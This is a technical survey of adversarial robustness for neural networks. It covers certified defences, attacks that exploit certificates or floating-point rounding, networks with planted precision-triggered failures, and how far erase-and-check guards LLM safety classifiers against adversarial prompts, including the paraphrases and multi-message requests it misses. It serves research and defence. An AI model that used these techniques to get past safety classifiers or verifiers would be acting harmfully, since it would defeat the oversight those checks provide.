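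They found the same problem in a real certified network. Its developers had proved an accuracy of 87 per cent on the MNIST test images even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. This can fade a white stroke to 60 per cent brightness and lighten a black background to 40 per cent. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

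For 37 per cent of the automatic images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones, at least 70 per cent of the evaluators agreed on a new digit. The certified network matched the human labels on only 63 per cent of the automatic images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. It kept the original label for 96 per cent of the automatic images, much as its certificates guaranteed. The proof was correct, but the 87 per cent figure is calculated as if the original label were right everywhere in the ball.

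Defences against small changes made this kind of error more common. On altered images that people had relabelled, an ordinary undefended network matched the new labels 51 per cent of the time. A network with the Binary-ABS defence matched them 8 per cent of the time, although it had scored 60 per cent accuracy under attack in an earlier evaluation with the same limit on the size of changes.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed an input closer to members of its own class than to members of any other. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could classify every new input by comparing it with a single labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

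Networks of the time withstood such large changes on only one image collection, MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites evidence that changes of 25/255 per pixel can fool human labellers. The 2026 certificates for CIFAR-10 cover at most 8/255, so for photographs the certified ball is probably too small more often than too large.

### Certified mistakes

Many harmless changes fall outside a norm ball. Moving a scanned digit one pixel to the right can turn pixels along its edges from black to white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet people would still read the same digit. A certificate for one measure of distance may also cover little under another. A certificate that covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an attacker can put the whole change into a single pixel.

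In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made large, smooth changes to pictures that left them looking natural, searching for ones that a certified classifier would mislabel and also certify. Against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with noise of σ = 0.5, the altered pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the originals. They claim that altered pictures generally get larger radii than natural ones, but their ImageNet results contradict this at the two higher noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the ImageNet average was 0.38 for altered pictures and 0.61 for the originals, perhaps because the attack tried only ten wrong labels per picture.

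Bound propagation had the same weakness. Nine small networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 per pixel gave an average of 28 per cent of natural images a correct label with a certificate. After the attack, 33 per cent of images received a wrong label with a certificate.

All of these certificates can be valid, because the inputs in the certified ball around an altered picture get the same label as that picture. The original picture lies outside the ball. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with an input. It illustrates this with a classifier that gives every input the same label, always with a 75 per cent vote. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would certify each of those labels to a radius of 0.34, including the wrong ones.

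Ghiasi and colleagues' conclusion is too strong if the threat model holds. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.5 and the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie inside the certified ball, where every input gets the same label, so the attack cannot have changed the label. If the label is wrong, the classifier was already wrong about the original. But the certificate cannot show that the attacker kept to the limit of 0.5, and Ghiasi and colleagues exploit this in the pictures they made.

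Certified accuracy on future inputs is only a statistical estimate. A figure of 35 per cent from 10,000 randomly drawn test images has a margin of error of about one percentage point. An operator can compute a new certificate for each incoming image, but usually doesn't know the correct label and so can't tell whether the certified prediction is correct.

### What certificates tell an attacker

The position paper also argues that certificates can help attackers, citing as evidence an attack from *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The attack skips the certified ball, where it cannot succeed, and takes a longer step. Once it finds an adversarial example, it computes a certificate for that too, which shows how far the attacker can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Moving back makes the change smaller and harder to notice.

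Against a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, the new attack made a median change of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet, the median was 1.14 for the new attack and 2.05 for projected gradient descent, but the new attack succeeded on 63 per cent of the pictures, compared with 82 per cent. The medians include only successful attacks, so the new attack's figure may be low partly because it failed on the harder pictures.

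Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the label, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. This may slow a black-box attacker, but a white-box attacker can compute the certificates even if only the label is released. The attack does not invalidate the certificates, since every adversarial example it finds lies outside the certified radius of the original input.

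The position paper considers two replies from defenders of certification. The first is that partial protection still improves security, and the second is that certification is currently a tool for specialists, so ease of use and wider adoption can come later. Cullen and colleagues answer that the word "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other protections, a likely result they call "security theatre". They base this prediction on how researchers present certificates, not on observations of users. The evidence on attacks is fairly consistent with the first reply, at least for CIFAR-10. There the certificates ruled out all successful changes inside the ball, but attacks that used the certificates succeeded outside it with changes about a tenth smaller.

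### Rounding in the program that runs

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1 in both formats.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such discrepancies to find adversarial examples that a verifier had declared impossible:

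1. Darken an image until the verifier only just declares the network robust on the ball around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball that comes closest to a wrong label.
3. Make tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the ball, until the running program mislabels it.

They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five standard methods of doing the network's calculations. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. One fast method, which has larger rounding errors than the other four, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

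The images were deliberately placed at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so this result doesn't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, certified none of the darkened MNIST images, but Jia and Rinard designed another network for which its certificate was false. They argue that verifying a slightly larger ball than the one claimed would still not guarantee robustness, because the verifier's own errors have no proven limit and a network can magnify tiny differences in its scores.

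Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted failures that depend on the machine. They added a neuron to an MNIST network that computes a sum like the one above and makes the network give wrong labels if the result indicates a particular precision. One version was 98.11 per cent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. In another, the trigger was the order of addition. With the same software on a graphics processor, this version was 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed them in batches of ten.

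One study tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, which the 2026 competition winner builds on, on networks altered to contain planted failures. All eight detected the failure that depended on batch size but missed the one triggered by a numerical precision different from the verifier's. They also missed the hardest of three failures triggered by the order of addition. None of the eight computing environments in the study triggered that last failure, although a different one might.

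A planted failure requires an attacker who can supply or alter the network, so it mainly threatens people who verify networks they got from someone else. For a network from a trusted source, the risk comes from inputs whose scores are nearly tied. Szász and colleagues suggest that a verifier should reproduce the exact precision, rounding and order of operations of the running program, which must be deterministic. Such a certificate would no longer apply if the operator changed the hardware or the batch size. Another possible solution is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

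### Which texts could a certificate cover?

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by 8/255 the way a pixel value can. The distance between two prompts can be measured by counting edits, but that count is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence with one edit, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing the meaning.

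A developer could instead define the set with a list of approved substitutes. If each of 20 words has four substitutes, the set contains $5^{20}$ texts, or about 95 trillion. A proof could cover all of them, but it would not cover a text in which an attacker used a word missing from the list or changed the word order.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) protects against added text with a method called erase-and-check, which runs a safety classifier on the prompt and on versions with some tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If the classifier recognises a harmful request and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The classifier flags that version, so the method blocks the prompt whatever the added tokens are. The proof does not require analysing the classifier's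 internals.

The number of texts to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives.

| What the attacker may add | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens, scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

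Each check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged one text in a thousand and the checks were independent, 21 checks would block 2 per cent of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would block 84 per cent. Real checks overlap heavily, so the increase should be smaller. The paper still reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the number of erased tokens grows, especially with the language model Llama 2, though it names running time as the method's main limitation.

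The erase-and-check certificate covers only harmful requests that the classifier flags in their plain form. It does not cover a paraphrase, a translation or a request spread over several messages, unless the classifier flags one of the texts it checks. The certificate can also guarantee a mistake. If a moderator pastes in a forbidden question and adds "Should I report this message?", the new prompt is harmless, but erase-and-check must block it because erasing the added words leaves the forbidden question.

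### Certifying a safety classifier's last layer

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) certifies regions of a safety classifier's internal representations, which avoids having to define a set of texts. A safety classifier built on a language model first turns a prompt into its internal representation, a list of numbers written as a vector $x$. The last layer then computes $w\cdot x+b$ and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

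They trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic texts through each. Then they drew a box around the resulting vectors. If coordinate $i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest value in the box is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i)+b.$$

For example, if $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$, the minimum of $w \cdot x + b$ over the box with $x_1$ from 1 to 3 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1 is 2 − 1 = 1. This converts to a score of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 would block every vector in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, however large the language model is.

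No classifier passed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several smaller ones. With the single box, failure was certain because some of the toxic texts used to build it scored as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds, and any box containing those texts' vectors contains a failure. An ordinary test on the 10,000 texts had therefore already found failures in the form of readable text.

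They also fitted a smooth probability distribution (one or more Gaussians) to the vectors and calculated how much of it lies above the threshold. The table compares these coverage figures with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts. The strict threshold is low enough to block all 100 toxic texts.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual threshold** | | | |
| Coverage of the fitted distribution | 55% | 90% | 80% |
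| Toxic texts blocked | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| **Strict threshold** | | | |
| Coverage of the fitted distribution | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 59% | 83% | 3% |

Coverage does not reliably indicate how many toxic texts a classifier blocks. Llama blocked all 100 but has lower coverage than GPT-2, which missed 15. The test is small, and the researchers used the same texts to set the thresholds. But BERT's coverage of 100 per cent is misleading even for the texts used to fit the distribution, because at least one of them scored 0.070, below the strict threshold of 0.13. At the strict threshold, BERT and GPT-2 also block more than half of the harmless texts.

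Getting from a region back to prompts is even harder. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a failing vector into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Even if a region passed, an attacker could look for a harmful prompt whose vector falls outside it. The vectors of new toxic texts from the same collection often fell outside the regions. The single box for Llama contained the vectors of only 23 per cent of the toxic texts that were not used to build it.

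An operator has to run the language model on a prompt to learn whether it falls inside a certified region, and the last layer then gives the score anyway. The certificate would add something if a proof showed that every prompt in a defined set, such as all versions of a request with approved substitutes, leads to a vector in the region. Such a proof would require bounds on all the earlier layers, and according to Kezins and colleagues, existing methods produce bounds too loose to be useful for deep language models.

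## Does a robust classifier exist for every task?

Even the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers fail on many images that an attacker has changed slightly. Better training might fix this, or these classifiers might be close to a limit that no classifier can pass. In 2018, several research groups proved that such limits exist for some tasks. Their proofs use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and don't depend on how the classifier works.

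### Almost every point is near a boundary

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1. If points are spread evenly over the sphere, a typical coordinate is therefore about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If we treat the first coordinate as height above the equator, nearly all points in high dimensions lie close to the equator, although the poles are at heights 1 and −1. In 1,000 dimensions, only about 0.08 per cent of the sphere is more than 0.1 away from the southern hemisphere.

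Any other set that covers half of the sphere is also close to nearly every point on it. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, of all such sets, a hemisphere has the least area within a given distance of it.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a limit on classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half, so nearly every point is close to one of them. Take a random input from class c. The probability that the classifier either mislabels it or gives another label to some point within distance ε is at least

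$$1-V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

where $V_c$ is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 99.6 per cent if $V_c=1$ and 99.2 per cent if $V_c=2$. Two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so 0.1 is a small change. If $V_c$ is above about 236, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

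The theorem counts every change of label, including correct ones. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) gives the example of a task whose true classes are the northern and southern hemispheres. Nearly every point lies close to the equator, so a small change can move it into the other class, and even a perfect classifier must then change its label. The changed inputs are not adversarial examples as defined here, because the new label is correct.

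In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a bound for any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing about 630 of the 150,528 colour values is enough to change the label of at least 99 per cent of the images in such a class. Dai and Gifford point out that the bound also applies to people. If a person labels whatever appears on a monitor and leaves static unlabelled, most of the labelled images must be within a few hundred changes of an unlabelled one. They mention line drawings, where a few strokes are enough to create meaning. The bound counts all possible images equally, and photographs are a negligible share of those, so we can't use it to judge how vulnerable a classifier is on photographs.

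### Errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) measured the distance to classifiers' actual errors in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifiers had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A rule that compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always right, and no change shorter than 0.15 can make it fail.

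"Adversarial Spheres" describes a neural network trained on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart. It made no errors on 20 million test points, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million, with 95 per cent confidence. Yet a gradient attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

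They also proved a limit for every classifier on this task. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The error region that stays furthest from the other points on the sphere is a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, even a cap covering 1 per cent of the sphere's area extends down to a height of 0.10 above the equator. The table applies the formula to other error rates.

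| Share of the inner sphere mislabelled | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.23 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 |

A developer would have to cut the error rate by a factor of 10,000 to roughly double the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. Networks of three designs came close to the limit, so the arrangement of their errors was about as good as the geometry allows.

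The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors, and another of their networks made none. Its boundary had the form $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2=1$, where the $z_i$ are the coordinates after a rotation, and it separates the classes perfectly if every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 values were in this range. With one million, 325 were outside it, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so values that are too high and too low average out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along a single faulty axis.

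### How concentrated are real images?

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere or any other simple shape. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For Euclidean distance, the probability is at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U_c$ is the highest density of the class. With ε = 1 this is 99.97 per cent for a class spread evenly over all possible images, which has $U_c=1$. But the guarantee disappears once $U_c$ exceeds about 3,400. If just twelve pixel values keep to half of their range, the density is already $2^{12}$, or 4,096.

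The strong correlation between neighbouring pixels in real images makes the density much higher still. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that nobody can know the exact limits for real images. They also show that having more dimensions does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the Euclidean length of the image and the change needed to fool every classifier.

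Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the premise on image data. Let μ(E) be the share of the data in a region E, and let $E_\varepsilon$ be the region together with every point within ε of it. The quantity to measure is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha\}.$$

An attacker who can move an input by up to ε succeeds from any point within ε of an error. A classifier with an ordinary risk of α therefore has an adversarial risk of at least h(α, ε), the lowest probability that any region of probability at least α can have after it is expanded by ε in every direction. On a high-dimensional sphere, h is close to 1 even for small α and ε. To show that h is small for a set of images, it is enough to find one such region that still has low probability after the expansion.

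Mahloujifar and colleagues covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, instead took everything on one side of a single flat boundary. They looked for a direction in which the images vary a lot, so that few lie just beyond the boundary. The table shows how much each region grew on test images.

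| Images | Change allowed per pixel | 2019 method | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.3 | 6.13% → 17.46% | 5.24% → 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The 2021 method also did better than the 2019 method on artificial data with a known answer. The smallest possible region after growth was 25.95 per cent. The 2021 method found one of 26.37 per cent, and the 2019 method found one of 89.75 per cent.

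Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was close to the limit, because its adversarial risk was 10.70 per cent and the best region they found at a similar error rate had a risk of 8.28 per cent. The later figure of 1.75 per cent undermines that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues' network had an adversarial risk of 52.96 per cent, far more than concentration requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

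Turning a slowly growing region into a classifier requires the correct label for every image outside the region, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm could learn these labels.

### The gap between classes

Classes that overlap or touch would also rule out a robust classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart classes are in standard image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference between corresponding pixel values.

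| Images | Usual attack size | Closest two training images of different classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the usual attack moves an image less than half the distance between the two closest images.

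Yang and colleagues prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that labels every input correctly, even after any change smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. This works because an input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

Applying this rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, not only the training images. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a known dog than to any known cat. Gaps between samples can mislead in high dimensions. If we drew 10,000 points from the two hemispheres in 500 dimensions, even the closest two would be about 1.25 apart, although the classes touch at the equator. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on the whole distribution, but argue that very close pairs must be rare, since none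 appear in the test sets. The concentration measurements are stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers chose each region using half of the images and measured its growth on the other half.

### The lowest risk any classifier could reach

When classes do come close together, the minimum adversarial risk depends on how many inputs conflict. Two inputs from different classes conflict if an attacker can turn both into the same input. The classifier gives that input one label, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two originals. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, use these conflicts to find the lowest adversarial risk that any two-class classifier can have.

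Suppose a filter sees only one number per message. Three legitimate messages have the values 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, three spam messages have 2.8, 3.6 and 5.0, and an attacker can move any value by up to 0.5. The attacker can then give a legitimate message and a spam message the same value if they are at most 1 apart, so every classifier is vulnerable on at least one of the two. The pairs 2.0 with 2.8 and 3.0 with 3.6 are both this close and share no message, so every classifier fails on at least two of the six messages under attack. A boundary at 2.9 achieves this minimum, since only the messages at 2.8 and 3.0 are vulnerable. Without an attacker, some function labels all six correctly.

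The general method pairs up all the inputs of two equally common classes. A pair costs 0 if its members conflict and 1 if they don't. Finding the pairing with the lowest average cost C is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. The minimum adversarial risk is

$$\tfrac12(1-C).$$

In the example, C and the minimum risk are both 1/3. This minimum is exact if the classifier can be any function, but is only a lower bound if the classifier must come from a restricted family, such as linear classifiers.

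The table above shows that no two CIFAR-10 training images conflict until the attacker can change each pixel by 0.106, or about 27/255. The minimum risk on these images is therefore zero at 8/255. Yang and colleagues report that earlier work also found a bound of zero for typical attack sizes. On MNIST, conflicts begin at 0.37, below the limit of 0.4 for the certified network discussed earlier, so no classifier can be robust at 0.4 on every training digit.

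With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of examples conflict is not enough to find the lowest possible error. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three examples, each from a different class, into a common input, but not all three. A classifier that can choose its labels at random can then be right half the time on each example. If the attacker can turn all three into the same input, the classifier can be right only a third of the time on average, even though the same pairs conflict. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore records conflicts among groups of any size in a hypergraph. Finding the exact minimum error this way takes too much computation, so the paper also gives simpler versions of the problem that provide a range for it.

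### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can find it

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, some algorithm can find one from relatively few examples, though its running time may be exponential. The paper also constructs a two-class task for which a classifier robust to large changes exists. This task is easy to learn with a linear classifier when there is no attacker, but no efficient algorithm in the "statistical query" model can learn it robustly, even against small changes. Algorithms in this model receive only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples.

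A second paper by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), drops this restriction on the algorithm and relies on a standard cryptographic assumption instead. A simplified task shows how such an assumption can help. Each input is a string of 1,000 bits followed by a bit that states the label. In class A, the string is random. In class B, it comes from a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits.

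Without an attacker, the classifier only has to read the last bit. An attacker who may change 50 bits can always set the last one to zero, so the classifier has to rely on the string. A slow classifier can compare the string with all $2^{128}$ possible outputs of the generator and answer B if any of them differs from it in at most 50 places. This works because random strings are almost never that close to an output, even after the attacker's changes. An efficient classifier can do hardly better than guess, since otherwise it could efficiently tell the generator's output from random bits.

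Such examples show that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is for photographs. Yang and colleagues found that classifiers trained with robust methods were much more accurate on training images than on test images, and that dropout, a standard remedy, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to poor generalisation to new images and stresses the amount of training data. These results suggest that the obstacle is a lack of data or suitable training methods, which developers may be able to remedy.

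Limits on computation can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks in which adversarial examples exist for many inputs, but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them.

### Smoothness and the size of the model

A classifier is easier to protect if its scores change slowly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its value can change per unit of distance between inputs. If each label's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the correct label's score exceeds every other by at least m, then no change to the input smaller than m/(2L) can alter the predicted label.

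Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, show that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Their theorem concerns functions with p parameters that predict a number from d features, trained on n examples. It assumes the following:

- The labels contain some noise, so that the input does not fully determine them.
- The function's output changes smoothly with its parameters, which have a limited size.
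- The inputs come from a concentrated distribution, like points on a sphere, or from a mixture of such distributions.

If the function fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Because the inputs are concentrated, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most of them, so it outputs at least one of the two labels, 0 or 1, with probability below about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. The chance that one fixed function fits n noisy labels is then roughly $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A family with p parameters contains about $\exp(p)$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to fit.

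CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, or about 154 million values in total (nd). A network with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and lowering that to 1 would take about 154 million. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these numbers indicate only the scale.

A large model satisfies the law but isn't necessarily smooth. A small model may be steep only far from any data, where the steepness does no harm, or it may avoid the limit by not fitting the noise. The third assumption is also doubtful for photographs, since Prescott and colleagues found little concentration in them. Mixtures of several clusters may fit better. The 2021 theorem covers predicting numbers, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need extra parameters too.

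### Does abstention make the task easier?

A classifier that may abstain can refuse altered inputs instead of labelling them correctly. Shafahi and colleagues note that their bounds do not apply to such a classifier, because it can leave most of the space unlabelled. An attacker can still make it less useful by altering ordinary images so that it refuses to label them.

Call a classifier with abstention a robust detector at distance ε if it labels an original input correctly and gives every input within ε either the same label or none. Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, without abstention, that is robust at distance ε/2 on the same originals:

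1. Take the input x′ that arrives, which may be an altered version of some original x.
2. Search every input within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector does not refuse.
3. Return the detector's label for that input.

The search always succeeds if the attacker moved x to an input x′ at most ε/2 away, because x itself is then within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. Any other input the search finds is also within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. If the detector accepts that input, it must label it correctly.

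A detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would therefore imply that a classifier exists with at least 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255. The adversarially trained network from 2024 reached roughly 74 per cent under attack at 8/255. A developer who reports such a detector is also implicitly claiming a great advance in robust classification, and should test the detector with particular care.

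The resulting classifier is too slow to use, because at 8/255 its search may have to cover $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits. A faster, gradient-based search might miss the inputs that the detector accepts. The slow search also limits what the reduction can rule out. If no classifier of any kind is robust at ε/2, for instance because too many inputs conflict, then no detector is robust at ε. But if robust classifiers exist and are too slow to run or too hard to learn, an efficient robust detector may still be possible.

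## Do diagonal arguments show that every classifier can be fooled?

The geometric limits on robustness depend on the distribution of the inputs, and for photographs they seem to be weak. Diagonal arguments don't depend on the distribution, but they don't show that attackers can fool every classifier. Given any rule f, a diagonal argument constructs a case whose correct label is the opposite of f's answer, so f gets that case wrong. This requires the correct label to depend on f's answer, which can happen when the inputs are computer programs, but only rarely when they are prompts and never when they are photographs.

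### A program that does the opposite

The best-known example in security comes from Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. A virus, for Cohen, is a program that infects other programs. Suppose someone claims to have a detector D that reads the code of any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker can then write a program with these instructions:

1. Run D on this program's own code.
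2. If D answers "harmless", infect other programs.
3. If D answers "virus", do nothing.

If D outputs "harmless", the program spreads, so D has missed a virus. If D outputs "virus", the program never infects anything, so D has raised a false alarm. If D runs forever, the program never gets past its first instruction, so it is harmless, but D never classifies it as harmless.

A program can examine its own code by reading its own file from the disk. It can also reproduce its code without the file, as quines do. Quines are programs that print their own code, and writing them is a standard amusement among programmers, according to *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*.

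Alan Turing had used the same inversion in the 1930s for the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops running. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) presents the proof, which starts by assuming that a universal decider exists. The next steps are to build a program that inverts the decider's answers and to consider what the decider outputs for that program.

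The attacker must have D before writing a program that defeats it. No single program defeats every detector, because a detector that always answers "virus" and one that always answers "harmless" cannot both be wrong about the same program. Cohen also concluded that any particular virus can be caught by some detection scheme, although any particular scheme can be evaded by some virus.

An attacker can evade a ban on programs that contain a copy of D by rewriting D so that it looks different but works the same, and Cohen's second result is that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a program are equivalent. *Metamorphism* (2026), a mathematical treatment of viruses that rewrite themselves, restates both results.

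### A sequence that defeats a predictor

The same trick works on a program that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones from the digits so far. If each new digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, every prediction is wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction in 1963 to argue against the idea of a universal method for learning from experience, and the information theorist Thomas Cover studied predictors of binary sequences in 1965.

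A predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, is wrong every time if each digit is chosen to be the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1 and the second digit is 0. The digits are then tied, so it guesses 0 and the third digit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Another predictor that alternates, starting with 1, would get the whole sequence right, although it would fail on a different sequence.

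For a deterministic predictor, exactly one sequence of each length makes every guess wrong. With 20 binary digits, that is one sequence in 1,048,576. Averaged over all sequences, every predictor is right half the time. So the argument proves a total failure exists, but someone who drew sequences at random would hardly ever see it. The argument also assumes that whoever picks the next digit can work out the guess in advance, which a predictor can prevent by guessing at random.

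### Which questions about programs have no general answer?

*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* points out that Cohen's argument still works if we replace "infects other programs" with almost anything else a program might do. Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, makes this precise. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

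To see why, suppose a detector could always determine whether a program will ever send an email. We could then use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program M ever stops, we would write a new program that first runs M with its network connection blocked and then sends an email. The new program sends the email only if M stops, so we could learn from the detector's answer whether M stops.

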